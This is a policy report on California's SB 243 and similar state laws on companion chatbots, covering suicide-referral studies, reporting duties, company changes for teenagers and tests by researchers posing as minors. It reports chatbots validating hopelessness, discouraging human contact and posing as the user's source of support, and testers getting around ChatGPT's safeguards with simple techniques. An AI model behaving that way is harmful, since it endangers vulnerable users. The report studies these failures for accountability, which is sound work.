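The strongest general-purpose models now almost always give a referral when a user clearly expresses suicidal thoughts, though they have not always done so. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested one open-source model, which nearly always expressed empathy and urged users to find help but did not consistently name a specific service. SB 243 requires a referral to crisis services, so many of those answers alone would not have met the requirement.

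In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 models from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 for each model. The simulated user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intent to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these recommendations named a specific resource. The models differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after it was refused. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight of the 17 models stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

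How often a chatbot repeats its recommendation to seek help is, on its own, a poor measure of good care. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in more than 90% of their replies during the refusals, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Asking about safety can help a chatbot detect danger, but it doesn't connect the user with anyone else. The models that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. This is a particular concern with companion chatbots, whose users may already prefer them to people.

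The severity of the first message had only a modest effect on persistence. Models continued through an average of 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intent to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. Severity mattered more after the change of subject, when 68.4% of conversations in the intent group included a new referral, compared with 40% in the passive group. The newer version persisted less in all five model lines for which the researchers could compare two versions. The data do not show why, but one guess is that developers wanted to make their chatbots less repetitive.

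These results do not show how companion apps behave. The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions, personas and extra filters that an app may add. Their simulated user also had no age or life story and always declined in the same words.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader) and four general assistants. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, both at an earlier stage of crisis, with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and at a later stage, with a plan. Another model judged the chatbots' replies against a rubric that six outside experts had reviewed.

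At the earlier stage, the rate of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general assistants. The researchers also counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness, discouraging contact with other people and replacing professional care. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances.

| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
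|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest assistants behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still behaved badly in most of them, so better detection alone would not have made it safe. Similarly, even the best model in *DistressBench* omitted a needed resource in 15.9% of the conversations where it had recognised distress.

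The companion apps also became worse at recognising danger as it grew, the opposite of what a crisis protocol should achieve. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations at the earlier stage, depending on the character, and in 16.7% to 28.3% once the person had a plan. Character.AI had announced in December 2024 that it would direct users to the national lifeline when it detected content about suicide or self-harm, as *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) reported.

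The test does not prove that Character.AI or Replika broke California law. The researchers work mainly for Singapore's government and gave the simulated users Singaporean backgrounds and ways of speaking, while an operator may show different notices to people in California. The rubric was applied to the chatbots' replies, so a separate pop-up might not have counted as a referral. The judge was an OpenAI model, which could have favoured OpenAI's own product. Still, the gap between 5.4% and 82.9% is too large to dismiss, and the products that inspired SB 243 had the worse results.

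A good crisis referral is only part of good support. Common Sense Media found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but often misjudges whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else. It recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support.

### Whether referrals lead people to seek help

Research on other kinds of referral suggests that most people who see a hotline number won't use it, although SB 243 assumes that they may. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis do not attend follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, changed behaviour. People who are most unwell are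 often the most reluctant to accept help, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

Anthropic tells users that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress. Counselling can help those who call even if few people do, so this does not conflict with the research on referrals. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Even if referrals led only 1% of them to contact a service, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

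Hotline numbers are therefore worth showing, but a chatbot could probably do more than repeat them. Gatekeeper training teaches people to find out why someone is refusing help and to work on that obstacle. A teenager might, for example, fear that the hotline will call the police, or have had a bad experience with a school counsellor. In the September 2026 test, chatbots urged users to seek outside help after a refusal in 8,818 replies, but only 173 of those replies (2%) asked what was stopping them. Researchers don't yet know which kind of follow-up works best, so it would be premature to write one into law. But a legislature could require operators to test what happens after a user refuses help, which SB 243 doesn't do.

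### What operators must report from July 2027

The yearly report goes to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which is part of the California Department of Public Health. Section 22603 lists its contents:

- the number of crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

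Reporting begins on 1 July 2027, but the law sets no deadline for the first report. Because the count covers the preceding calendar year, the first report should cover all of 2026. An operator that starts counting in July 2027 will be 18 months late. Bass, Berry & Sims therefore advises companies to keep logs that can produce an accurate total, and to change their supplier contracts if necessary.

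Read literally, the last item in the list implies that operators forbid their chatbots from discussing suicidal thoughts at all, even though the protocol must refer suicidal users to help. An operator whose chatbot asks users directly whether they are safe could reasonably describe its limits on harmful responses instead, but the text does not clearly say that this would comply.

A report may include only the listed information and no identifiers or personal information about users. The office must post data from the reports on its website. The ban on personal information protects people who have disclosed suicidal thoughts, but the word "only" also seems to exclude harmless context, such as the total number of conversations or users. An operator might be able to include its detection rates by describing them as part of its protocol.

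Section 22603 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This requirement fits the July 2025 version of the bill better, because that version required counts of suicidal thoughts, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. The final law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation but not to report it. The reporting duty starts in July 2027, but the measurement requirement has no such start date, so it has arguably applied since January 2026.

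The Daily Journal noted that SB 243 offers no guidance on suitable methods. Hanson knows of no highly accurate and generally validated method of predicting self-harm that works at scale outside clinical settings. A clinical questionnaire depends on a patient answering set questions, while a chatbot has to interpret whatever a user types. Operators can reasonably base their categories on an established clinical scale and check their software against clinicians' judgement. Anthropic and Inflection refer to evidence-based methods in their protocols, but neither names a scale or gives an error rate.

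In *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025), the California Department of Public Health said it would review the data to develop further policy recommendations. It expected the reports to help it understand "the scope and nuances" of suicide-related issues on companion platforms. The release did not include a reporting form or say what counts as a referral.

Without a definition of "notification", two honest companies could count the same conversation differently. If every reply that mentions a hotline counts, a chatbot that gives the number and then repeats it through ten refusals makes 11 referrals, while one that stops after the first mention makes one. If only a banner counts, both might report one. The law also doesn't specify whether to count referrals worldwide or only those to users in California, so a company with most of its users abroad could report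 very different numbers depending on which it chooses.

### Why the count reflects the detector as well as the need

Even with a perfect definition, the number of referrals would be a poor guide to the number of suicidal users. Suppose an app has 1,000,000 conversations in a year, and 1,000 of them involve real suicidal thoughts. Detector A catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Detector B catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Each flag produces one referral.

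| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 900 | 600 |
| Real cases missed | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Referrals reported | 10,890 | 1,599 |
| Share of referrals that reach a real case | 8.3% | 37.5% |

Detector A produces almost seven times as many referrals from the same conversations. Most of the difference comes from false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many of them across 999,000 conversations without suicidal thoughts. The example's rate of one conversation in 1,000 is of the same order as OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, but that estimate counts users rather than conversations and depends on OpenAI's own detection methods.

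Detector A missed 300 fewer people than the other detector, but a reader who saw only the two totals might think that its app had far more suicidal users or was more dangerous. Detector A is probably the better choice if a referral is just a banner that most users can ignore. It might not be if each flag stopped the conversation or sent it to a human reviewer, because Detector A would then needlessly interrupt thousands of people or require nearly seven times as many reviews.

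Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the number of real cases doubled to 2,000 while the total number of conversations stayed the same, Detector A's count would rise only from 10,890 to 11,780, or about 8%. Detector B's would rise from 1,599 to 2,198, or about 37%. An operator could easily cause a larger change by adjusting the detector's threshold. It would have a reason to lower the count if journalists treated a high one as a sign of a dangerous product, and nobody outside the company has to audit the number.

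The state could estimate the real number of cases if it knew more about the detector. Let *N* be the number of conversations, *R* the number with real suicidal thoughts, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate. The number of referrals, *C*, is then:

*C* = *sR* + *f*(*N* − *R*)

Solving for *R* gives:

*R* = (*C* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*)

For Detector A, this gives (10,890 − 10,000) / 0.89 = 1,000, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the operator believed the rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, the formula would give only about 438 cases. To use the formula, the Office of Suicide Prevention would need both error rates and the total number of conversations, and section 22603 does not require operators to report any of them.

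## How companies responded, from late 2025 through 2026

Operators do not have to report anything to the state until July 2027, so the evidence of how they responded comes from their own announcements and help pages, and from researchers who posed as children to test the chatbots. Character.AI and OpenAI substantially changed their products for teenagers around the time SB 243 took effect. But some of those changes began before Newsom signed the law, and the companies mostly gave other reasons for the rest.

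### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, 16 days after the signing, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and later to less. The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

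The company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly". It had also heard from safety experts and parents. Its explanation mentioned regulators but not SB 243. Several families were suing the company at the time, and Fortune linked the decision to their lawsuits.

SB 243 did not require a step as drastic as Character.AI's. The company's decision looks more like the exclusion of minors that opponents of AB 1064 had predicted that bill would cause.

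In place of chat, Character.AI offered teenagers Stories, a visual format in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. The company began phasing out chat for teenagers in the United States on 24 November and then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Teenagers could still make videos with the characters. A story with a few choices is less likely than a chat to meet SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, because it gives the user less chance to form a lasting relationship with a character.

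Character.AI's legal trouble continued after the new policy. In early 2026 Kentucky sued the company, becoming the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The complaint alleges that minors can easily get around the company's age limits and content filters.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", again without naming a particular law. The app stayed online, and the company hoped to find a buyer who would keep it running. Otherwise, the company would shut it down.

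Disney made the opening bid, which covers only some of the assets. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The app that did most to inspire SB 243 may therefore close before its first yearly report is due.

### OpenAI builds a separate mode for teenagers

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added protections in stages.

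| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break during long sessions |
| September 2025 | Parental controls |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 in the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction |
| 16 July 2026 | More frequent break reminders for teenagers and more kinds of alert for parents |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, which combines and extends the earlier protections |

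The first two changes came before Newsom signed SB 243, and the break reminders began three weeks before the Raines sued. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said the reminders would help people leave once they had finished what they came for. There is no evidence that the bill, which was then in the Assembly, prompted the reminders, though the company may have been watching it.

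OpenAI introduced age prediction 19 days after SB 243 took effect, so the timing is more suggestive of a link to the law. But OpenAI had already published early plans for it, and SB 243 does not require age assurance. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) credits expert advice and research on child development. The company had another reason to prepare for age checks. In early 2026 it agreed with Common Sense Media on a proposed California ballot measure that would have required age assurance, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*.

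OpenAI's summer announcements, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), also present the changes as the company's own policy, developed with outside experts. Neither mentions SB 243 or the lawsuits. OpenAI faces dozens of injury claims and has an obvious reason not to describe a safety feature as a response to them, so these explanations are weak evidence of its motives.

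ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to link their accounts. The parent can then block access during set hours and switch off features such as voice mode and image generation, but cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that lets the company use a teenager's conversations to improve its models is on unless a parent turns it off.

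OpenAI may also alert a linked parent if its software and trained reviewers find signs of a serious self-harm risk. It added alerts in July 2026 for accounts it had closed over violent threats, and in August for some situations involving eating disorders.

ChatGPT for Teens restricts how the chatbot talks to teenagers more than SB 243 does. ChatGPT may not use romantic language or terms of endearment with them, and OpenAI more strongly instructs it not to suggest that it has feelings, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's rules also bar written sexual role-play, which SB 243 leaves largely unregulated.

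OpenAI is less specific about the reminders that SB 243 does require. Its help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, updated around the start of December 2026, describes reminders that "may encourage breaks" and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool, but gives no interval. If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, OpenAI must by default remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours. ChatGPT may well meet that standard, but a parent could not tell from the help page.

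### How age prediction works and how adults appeal

Age prediction estimates whether a user is a minor based on how they use their account. OpenAI's system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how their usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

No single signal is reliable. A question about eighth-grade algebra could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. If the account is also new, active mainly after school and on weekends, and often used for homework questions, the user is much more likely to be a minor. OpenAI does not explain on the help page how the system weighs the signals.

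If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on the teen protections, even if the user gave an adult's birth date. OpenAI says ChatGPT also uses the safer version when the user's age is uncertain or there is too little information to estimate it.

The age estimate can change, so an adult may lose access to some content after using ChatGPT normally for months. OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt in the app. To appeal, the user selects the option to verify their age in the account settings and follows the steps set by Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

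Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check and does not pass it to OpenAI, which receives only a birth date or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that person's age. People who don't want OpenAI to guess their age can use the same check if it is available for their account, but they have to give Persona a selfie or document. Parents cannot complete the check for a teenager whom OpenAI has mistaken for an adult.

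Character.AI introduced a similar system in November 2025. It estimates age from login information and activity on the platform, and at first it applied only to accounts in the United States (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Futurism reported that the tool also analyses users' chats and connected accounts. The system puts anyone it classifies as a minor straight into the restricted version. An adult can appeal to Persona with a selfie and may have to provide a government document if the selfie is inconclusive (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

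Detecting minors involves the same tradeoff as detecting suicidal thoughts. A more cautious system misses fewer minors but misclassifies more adults as minors, and those adults lose some freedom and perhaps some privacy.

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is imperfect, but neither its January announcement nor its help page gives a rate for how often it mistakes adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults. Adults complained soon after the global launch that ChatGPT had classified them as teenagers, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but if ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and misclassified even 1% of them, 9 million adults would be in teen mode.

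### Meta, Google, xAI and smaller companies

Meta lets people chat with its general assistant, Meta AI, and with separate AI characters. In October 2025 it said parents would be able to switch off teenagers' private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Dawan Africa reported that by August 2026 Meta had also announced a feature for parents to supervise how their teenagers use Meta AI. Meta also alerts parents to conversations about self-harm, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens*.

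Meta's largest commitments on age came from a lawsuit about social media. On 26 August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 states, which cut short a federal trial. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Instagram and Facebook will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Most of the changes will last ten years and apply only in the United States.

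The settlement also addresses errors in age estimation, which OpenAI does not quantify. Meta must improve its age estimates, submit them to regular outside audits and meet specific goals for how often it mistakes a minor for an adult. SB 243 requires none of this. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, welcomed the agreement but objected that it lets Meta define harm. A child can still see harmful material within the two hours.

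Axios reported that Google expanded children's access to its Gemini assistant in August 2026 by turning it on in Google Classroom, its software for schools. A supervised school account is very different from a private companion app, but general assistants that can hold personal conversations are reaching more children.

Regulators' main concern about xAI has been sexual images. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 into sexually explicit material made with Grok without the subjects' consent, and 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action nine days later, according to Bloomberg Government. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images of children. These cases concern what Grok produces about people, whereas SB 243's rule on sexual content covers what a chatbot shows or tells a known minor.

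Smaller companies made the clearest references to SB 243. Judging by their wording, the self-harm protocols of Inflection AI and JanitorAI are responses to the law. These protocols are also far less burdensome than removing a product's main feature for 2 million users.

### Tests by researchers posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the more extensive of two tests of ChatGPT's teen protections in 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts. Testers tried them in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched.

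After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe kinds of harm, and still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. But it reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and said that some protections had worsened since the launch.

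Repeating the same prompts is a good way to measure change, but the teen mode did not necessarily cause the decline, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model at about the same time. Not every missed referral would breach SB 243, because the institute tested several mental health conditions and the law's referral duty covers only suicide and self-harm.

Testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. In the most important result for SB 243, ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. As in the example of the 13-year-old with a false birth date, OpenAI could argue that the company itself did not know the user was a minor, but that would be awkward because it advertises its ability to detect minors.

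OpenAI's system relies partly on long-term patterns, so it might recognise a real child after several months. Adult testers may also use their accounts at different times of day, and in different ways, than children do. But neither point explains why a plain statement of age, which the chatbot understood, was not enough.

The institute receives money from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, while Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws. The institute therefore has reasons both to favor the companies and to criticize them.

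The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, published the second test, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% after testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The harmful responses included advice on self-harm.

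*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail on what is almost certainly the same test. In October, researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They waited at least a day before starting the test and judged 49 of 120 initial answers (41%) harmful.

The 41% figure describes answers to questions the researchers chose to test dangerous subjects, not the share of a typical child's conversations that are harmful. The group also has a stake in the result, because its earlier research supports Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

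Both tests found that alerts to parents often failed. The Youth AI Safety Institute received none from more than a dozen new accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects triggered alerts, so the institute suspected that alerts depend on an account's history.

But in the four-country test, the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, even though the teenagers' accounts were new. The American and Canadian parent accounts received no warning for at least five days after testing ended. A difference between countries would explain these results better than account history would, although four accounts are far too few to establish one. SB 243 does not require alerts to parents, so these failures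 do not violate it, but they could still matter if a parent relied on OpenAI's promise of an alert.

AI companies also test each other's products. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Competitors have the resources for such testing, but they are hardly independent.

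### What a test of SB 243 would have to measure

The two tests of ChatGPT compared the product with OpenAI's promises and with the testers' own standards. A compliance test would instead compare it with the duties in the statute. The simplest version would use accounts registered with a minor's age, because the operator could then hardly deny knowing that the user was a minor.

| Duty | Test | Result to record |
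|---|---|---|
| Tell known minors that the chatbot is AI | Open an account as a 15-year-old and start a chat | Whether the disclosure appears, and its wording |
| Remind known minors to take a break | Keep chatting for more than three hours, once without stopping and once with a meal break | When each reminder appears, and whether it also says the chatbot is not human |
| Limit sexual content for known minors | Send escalating requests under a protocol that lawyers and child-safety experts have approved | Refusals, images and direct encouragement, with written role-play counted separately |
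| Refer users at risk to crisis services | Send messages written by clinicians, from explicit to indirect, on adult and minor accounts | Whether a specific service appears anywhere on the screen |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Check the app and website as a new user | Whether the warning appears where people use the chatbot |

Testers would need to work from California and save the whole screen instead of just the chatbot's replies, to avoid missing a local notice or a banner.

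A few test conversations would not be enough to show that a chatbot complies, because chatbots do not always respond in the same way. Suppose a chatbot omits a required referral in one of every 20 conversations on average. A tester who ran 20 independent conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no failures (0.95^20) and could easily conclude that the chatbot always complied. With 60 conversations, that chance falls to about 5%.

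Testers could register a second set of accounts as adults and reveal a younger age later, but it would be hard to find out what the operator knew. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a study of a Colorado privacy law, suggests one approach. It looked for information about users' ages in the data that passed between the Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI apps and the companies' servers. If that data began to label an account as a child's after the user wrote "I'm 13", the operator would struggle to claim that it didn't know. If no label appeared, the test would be inconclusive, because the company could hold the same information in systems that outsiders cannot see.

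## 2026: other states' chatbot laws and federal efforts to override state rules

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed her state's bill in June (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

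All 12 laws require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The other states largely followed California and New York on those two points. They differ much more on which chatbots to cover and how to treat minors, and several adopted ideas that California had considered and dropped in 2025.

### Three newer laws beside SB 243

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) sets no effective date, so it takes effect on the same day under the state's default rule. Colorado's act was due to take effect on 12 August 2026, but operators' duties begin on 1 January 2027 and their yearly reports on 1 July 2027, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

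| Law | Chatbots covered | AI notices | When the rules for minors apply | Self-harm duties | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Human-like and capable of meeting social needs | Anyone who could be misled; known minors at least every three hours | Operator knows the user is a minor | Prevent harmful content; refer users to crisis services | Injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |
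| Oregon, SB 1546 | Designed to simulate a relationship, with three listed behaviours | Anyone who could be misled; minors at least every three hours | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | As in California, plus further intervention if the user continues | Injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Human-like and able to sustain a relationship | Everyone at the start and every three hours; minors every hour | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | As in California, plus eating disorders | Attorney general and injured people, under consumer law |
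| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation | Everyone, every three hours | Operator knows, and must estimate users' ages | Refer users to crisis services; escalate repeated or severe cases | Attorney general |

Washington's hourly reminder for minors will reach many more children than California's, which comes every three hours. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that Washington does not require the reminder to suggest a break. The Forum also expects some companies to use the one-hour interval for everyone, because that is simpler than setting different intervals for different ages.

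### Which chatbots the other states cover

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* treats SB 243 as the model for definitions based on what a chatbot can do. Washington used that model but removed the phrase about social needs. Its law clearly covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, while lawyers in California disagree about whether SB 243 has the same limit. An assistant built without memory probably falls outside Washington's law.

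Washington's exclusion for business tools has an extra condition. A customer service bot loses the exclusion if it sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A hotel concierge bot that asks about a guest's divorce would probably lose it.

Oregon's law is narrower than SB 243. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never raises an emotional subject on its own could fall outside Oregon's law even if SB 243 covers it. Because Oregon's law uses the word "designed", companies can also argue that they did not intend their system to simulate such a relationship, an argument they do not have in California.

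Colorado's law, by contrast, applies to any publicly accessible AI system that primarily simulates human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The definition does not mention memory, relationships or social needs, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT very probably meets it. Tobey and colleagues find similarly broad wording in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Legislators in those states avoided California's argument over what counts as companionship, but they rely more on exemptions to exclude ordinary business software.

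### Rules for minors that California had dropped

A few months after California deleted the reward ban from SB 243, Oregon adopted a very similar one. Its law requires operators to take reasonable measures to avoid giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", in order to maximise the time they spend with the chatbot. Colorado prohibits points and rewards that encourage minors to use the service more.

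Washington goes further with a list of eight manipulative techniques, including excessive praise meant to build attachment, romantic bonding, encouraging a minor to keep secrets from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Both Oregon and Washington also target chatbots that respond with feigned loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave. SB 243 has no rule against such replies.

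Some terms in Washington's law are hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not define "excessive praise", and that a rule about trusted adults is awkward when a child is being abused at home. It might be unclear, for example, whether a tutor bot that congratulates a struggling pupil five times in an hour is praising excessively. But operators only have to take reasonable measures, and many of the listed behaviours, such as pleading with a child not to log off, are fairly easy to recognise.

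Washington and Oregon also address written sexual and romantic content, which SB 243 mostly does not regulate. Washington's rule covers "suggestive dialogue" with minors. Oregon's covers sexual innuendo and simulated romantic interest, but it may leave a gap because it requires operators to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person think the chatbot is human, "including" romantic ones. A company could argue that an openly artificial character misleads nobody, so its flirting is allowed. A court would probably reject that reading because it would give the listed examples little effect, but clearer drafting would have avoided the argument.

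The states also differ on what an operator must know about a user's age before protections for minors apply. Under Oregon's standard, the 13-year-old who gave an adult's birth date might gain protection once she had repeatedly mentioned her eighth-grade teacher, because those messages give the operator reason to believe she is a minor. Washington's rules for minors apply to any chatbot directed to minors, whatever the operator knows about a particular user. Colorado requires operators to estimate ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Georgia also requires age estimation but, according to Tobey and colleagues, only in proportion to the risk that a child will reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

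Connecticut's law departs most sharply from SB 243. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. This is close to the test in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed because he feared it would amount to a total ban. Companies' response in Connecticut in 2027 may show whether he was right. If they keep serving teenagers with a restricted product instead of shutting them out, his fear was probably exaggerated.

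Colorado may do the most to clarify what the vague duties in chatbot laws require. On 11 August 2026 its attorney general proposed rules listing what he would consider when judging whether an operator's measures were good enough, such as the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its testing, monitoring and records. Tobey and colleagues expect other states' courts and regulators to look at the final rules, since no other state with such a law has comparable guidance. California's courts would not have to follow them, but SB 243 also uses the phrase "reasonable measures".

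### Self-harm duties and lawsuits

SB 243 does not tell operators what to do if a user ignores a hotline number and keeps talking about suicide. Oregon's law requires the protocol to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how the chatbot "provides additional intervention" for such a user, but does not define the intervention. The Future of Privacy Forum compares this requirement with an unsuccessful Virginia bill that would have made operators try to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases, an idea that raised serious concerns about privacy and users' safety. An Oregon operator could probably comply with something much milder, such as follow-up questions written by clinicians.

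Washington may produce the first public figures on crisis referrals. From 1 January 2027, operators must publish the number of referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year, on their websites and in their apps. Read literally, the law requires a figure for 2026, six months before California's reporting begins. An operator could object that Washington did not require it to count referrals in 2026, but if it also serves California, it will need that year's total anyway. Oregon's reports are due by 31 December each year, and all these counts will be as hard to interpret as California's.

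Oregon copied California's right to sue, including the $1,000 minimum in damages. Washington instead made a violation an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that courts there may triple damages, but that the law sets no minimum. Private claims under that act also require an injury to business or property, which could exclude much of the psychological harm legislators had in mind. A family in Oregon may therefore have a better claim than one in Washington, even though Washington's rules for minors are more detailed.

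Idaho does not let people sue under its chatbot law. Its attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if these are higher, according to PRIA's *Idaho S 1297* (2026). $500,000 is a small expense for a company the size of Google. Colorado's penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a press release from Healthier Colorado, which supported the bill.

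### Google and the lobbying over state bills

Many of the 2026 bills closely resembled one another. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published that March, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. These bills shared a structure with Oregon's law but added terms that favoured companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular products from Google and Meta. The bills restricted lawsuits, and the strictest let only the attorney general enforce them. They also narrowed when a company owed extra duties to children. Arizona's bill, for example, protected only "an account holder who is a minor", which would have left out children who used a chatbot without an account.

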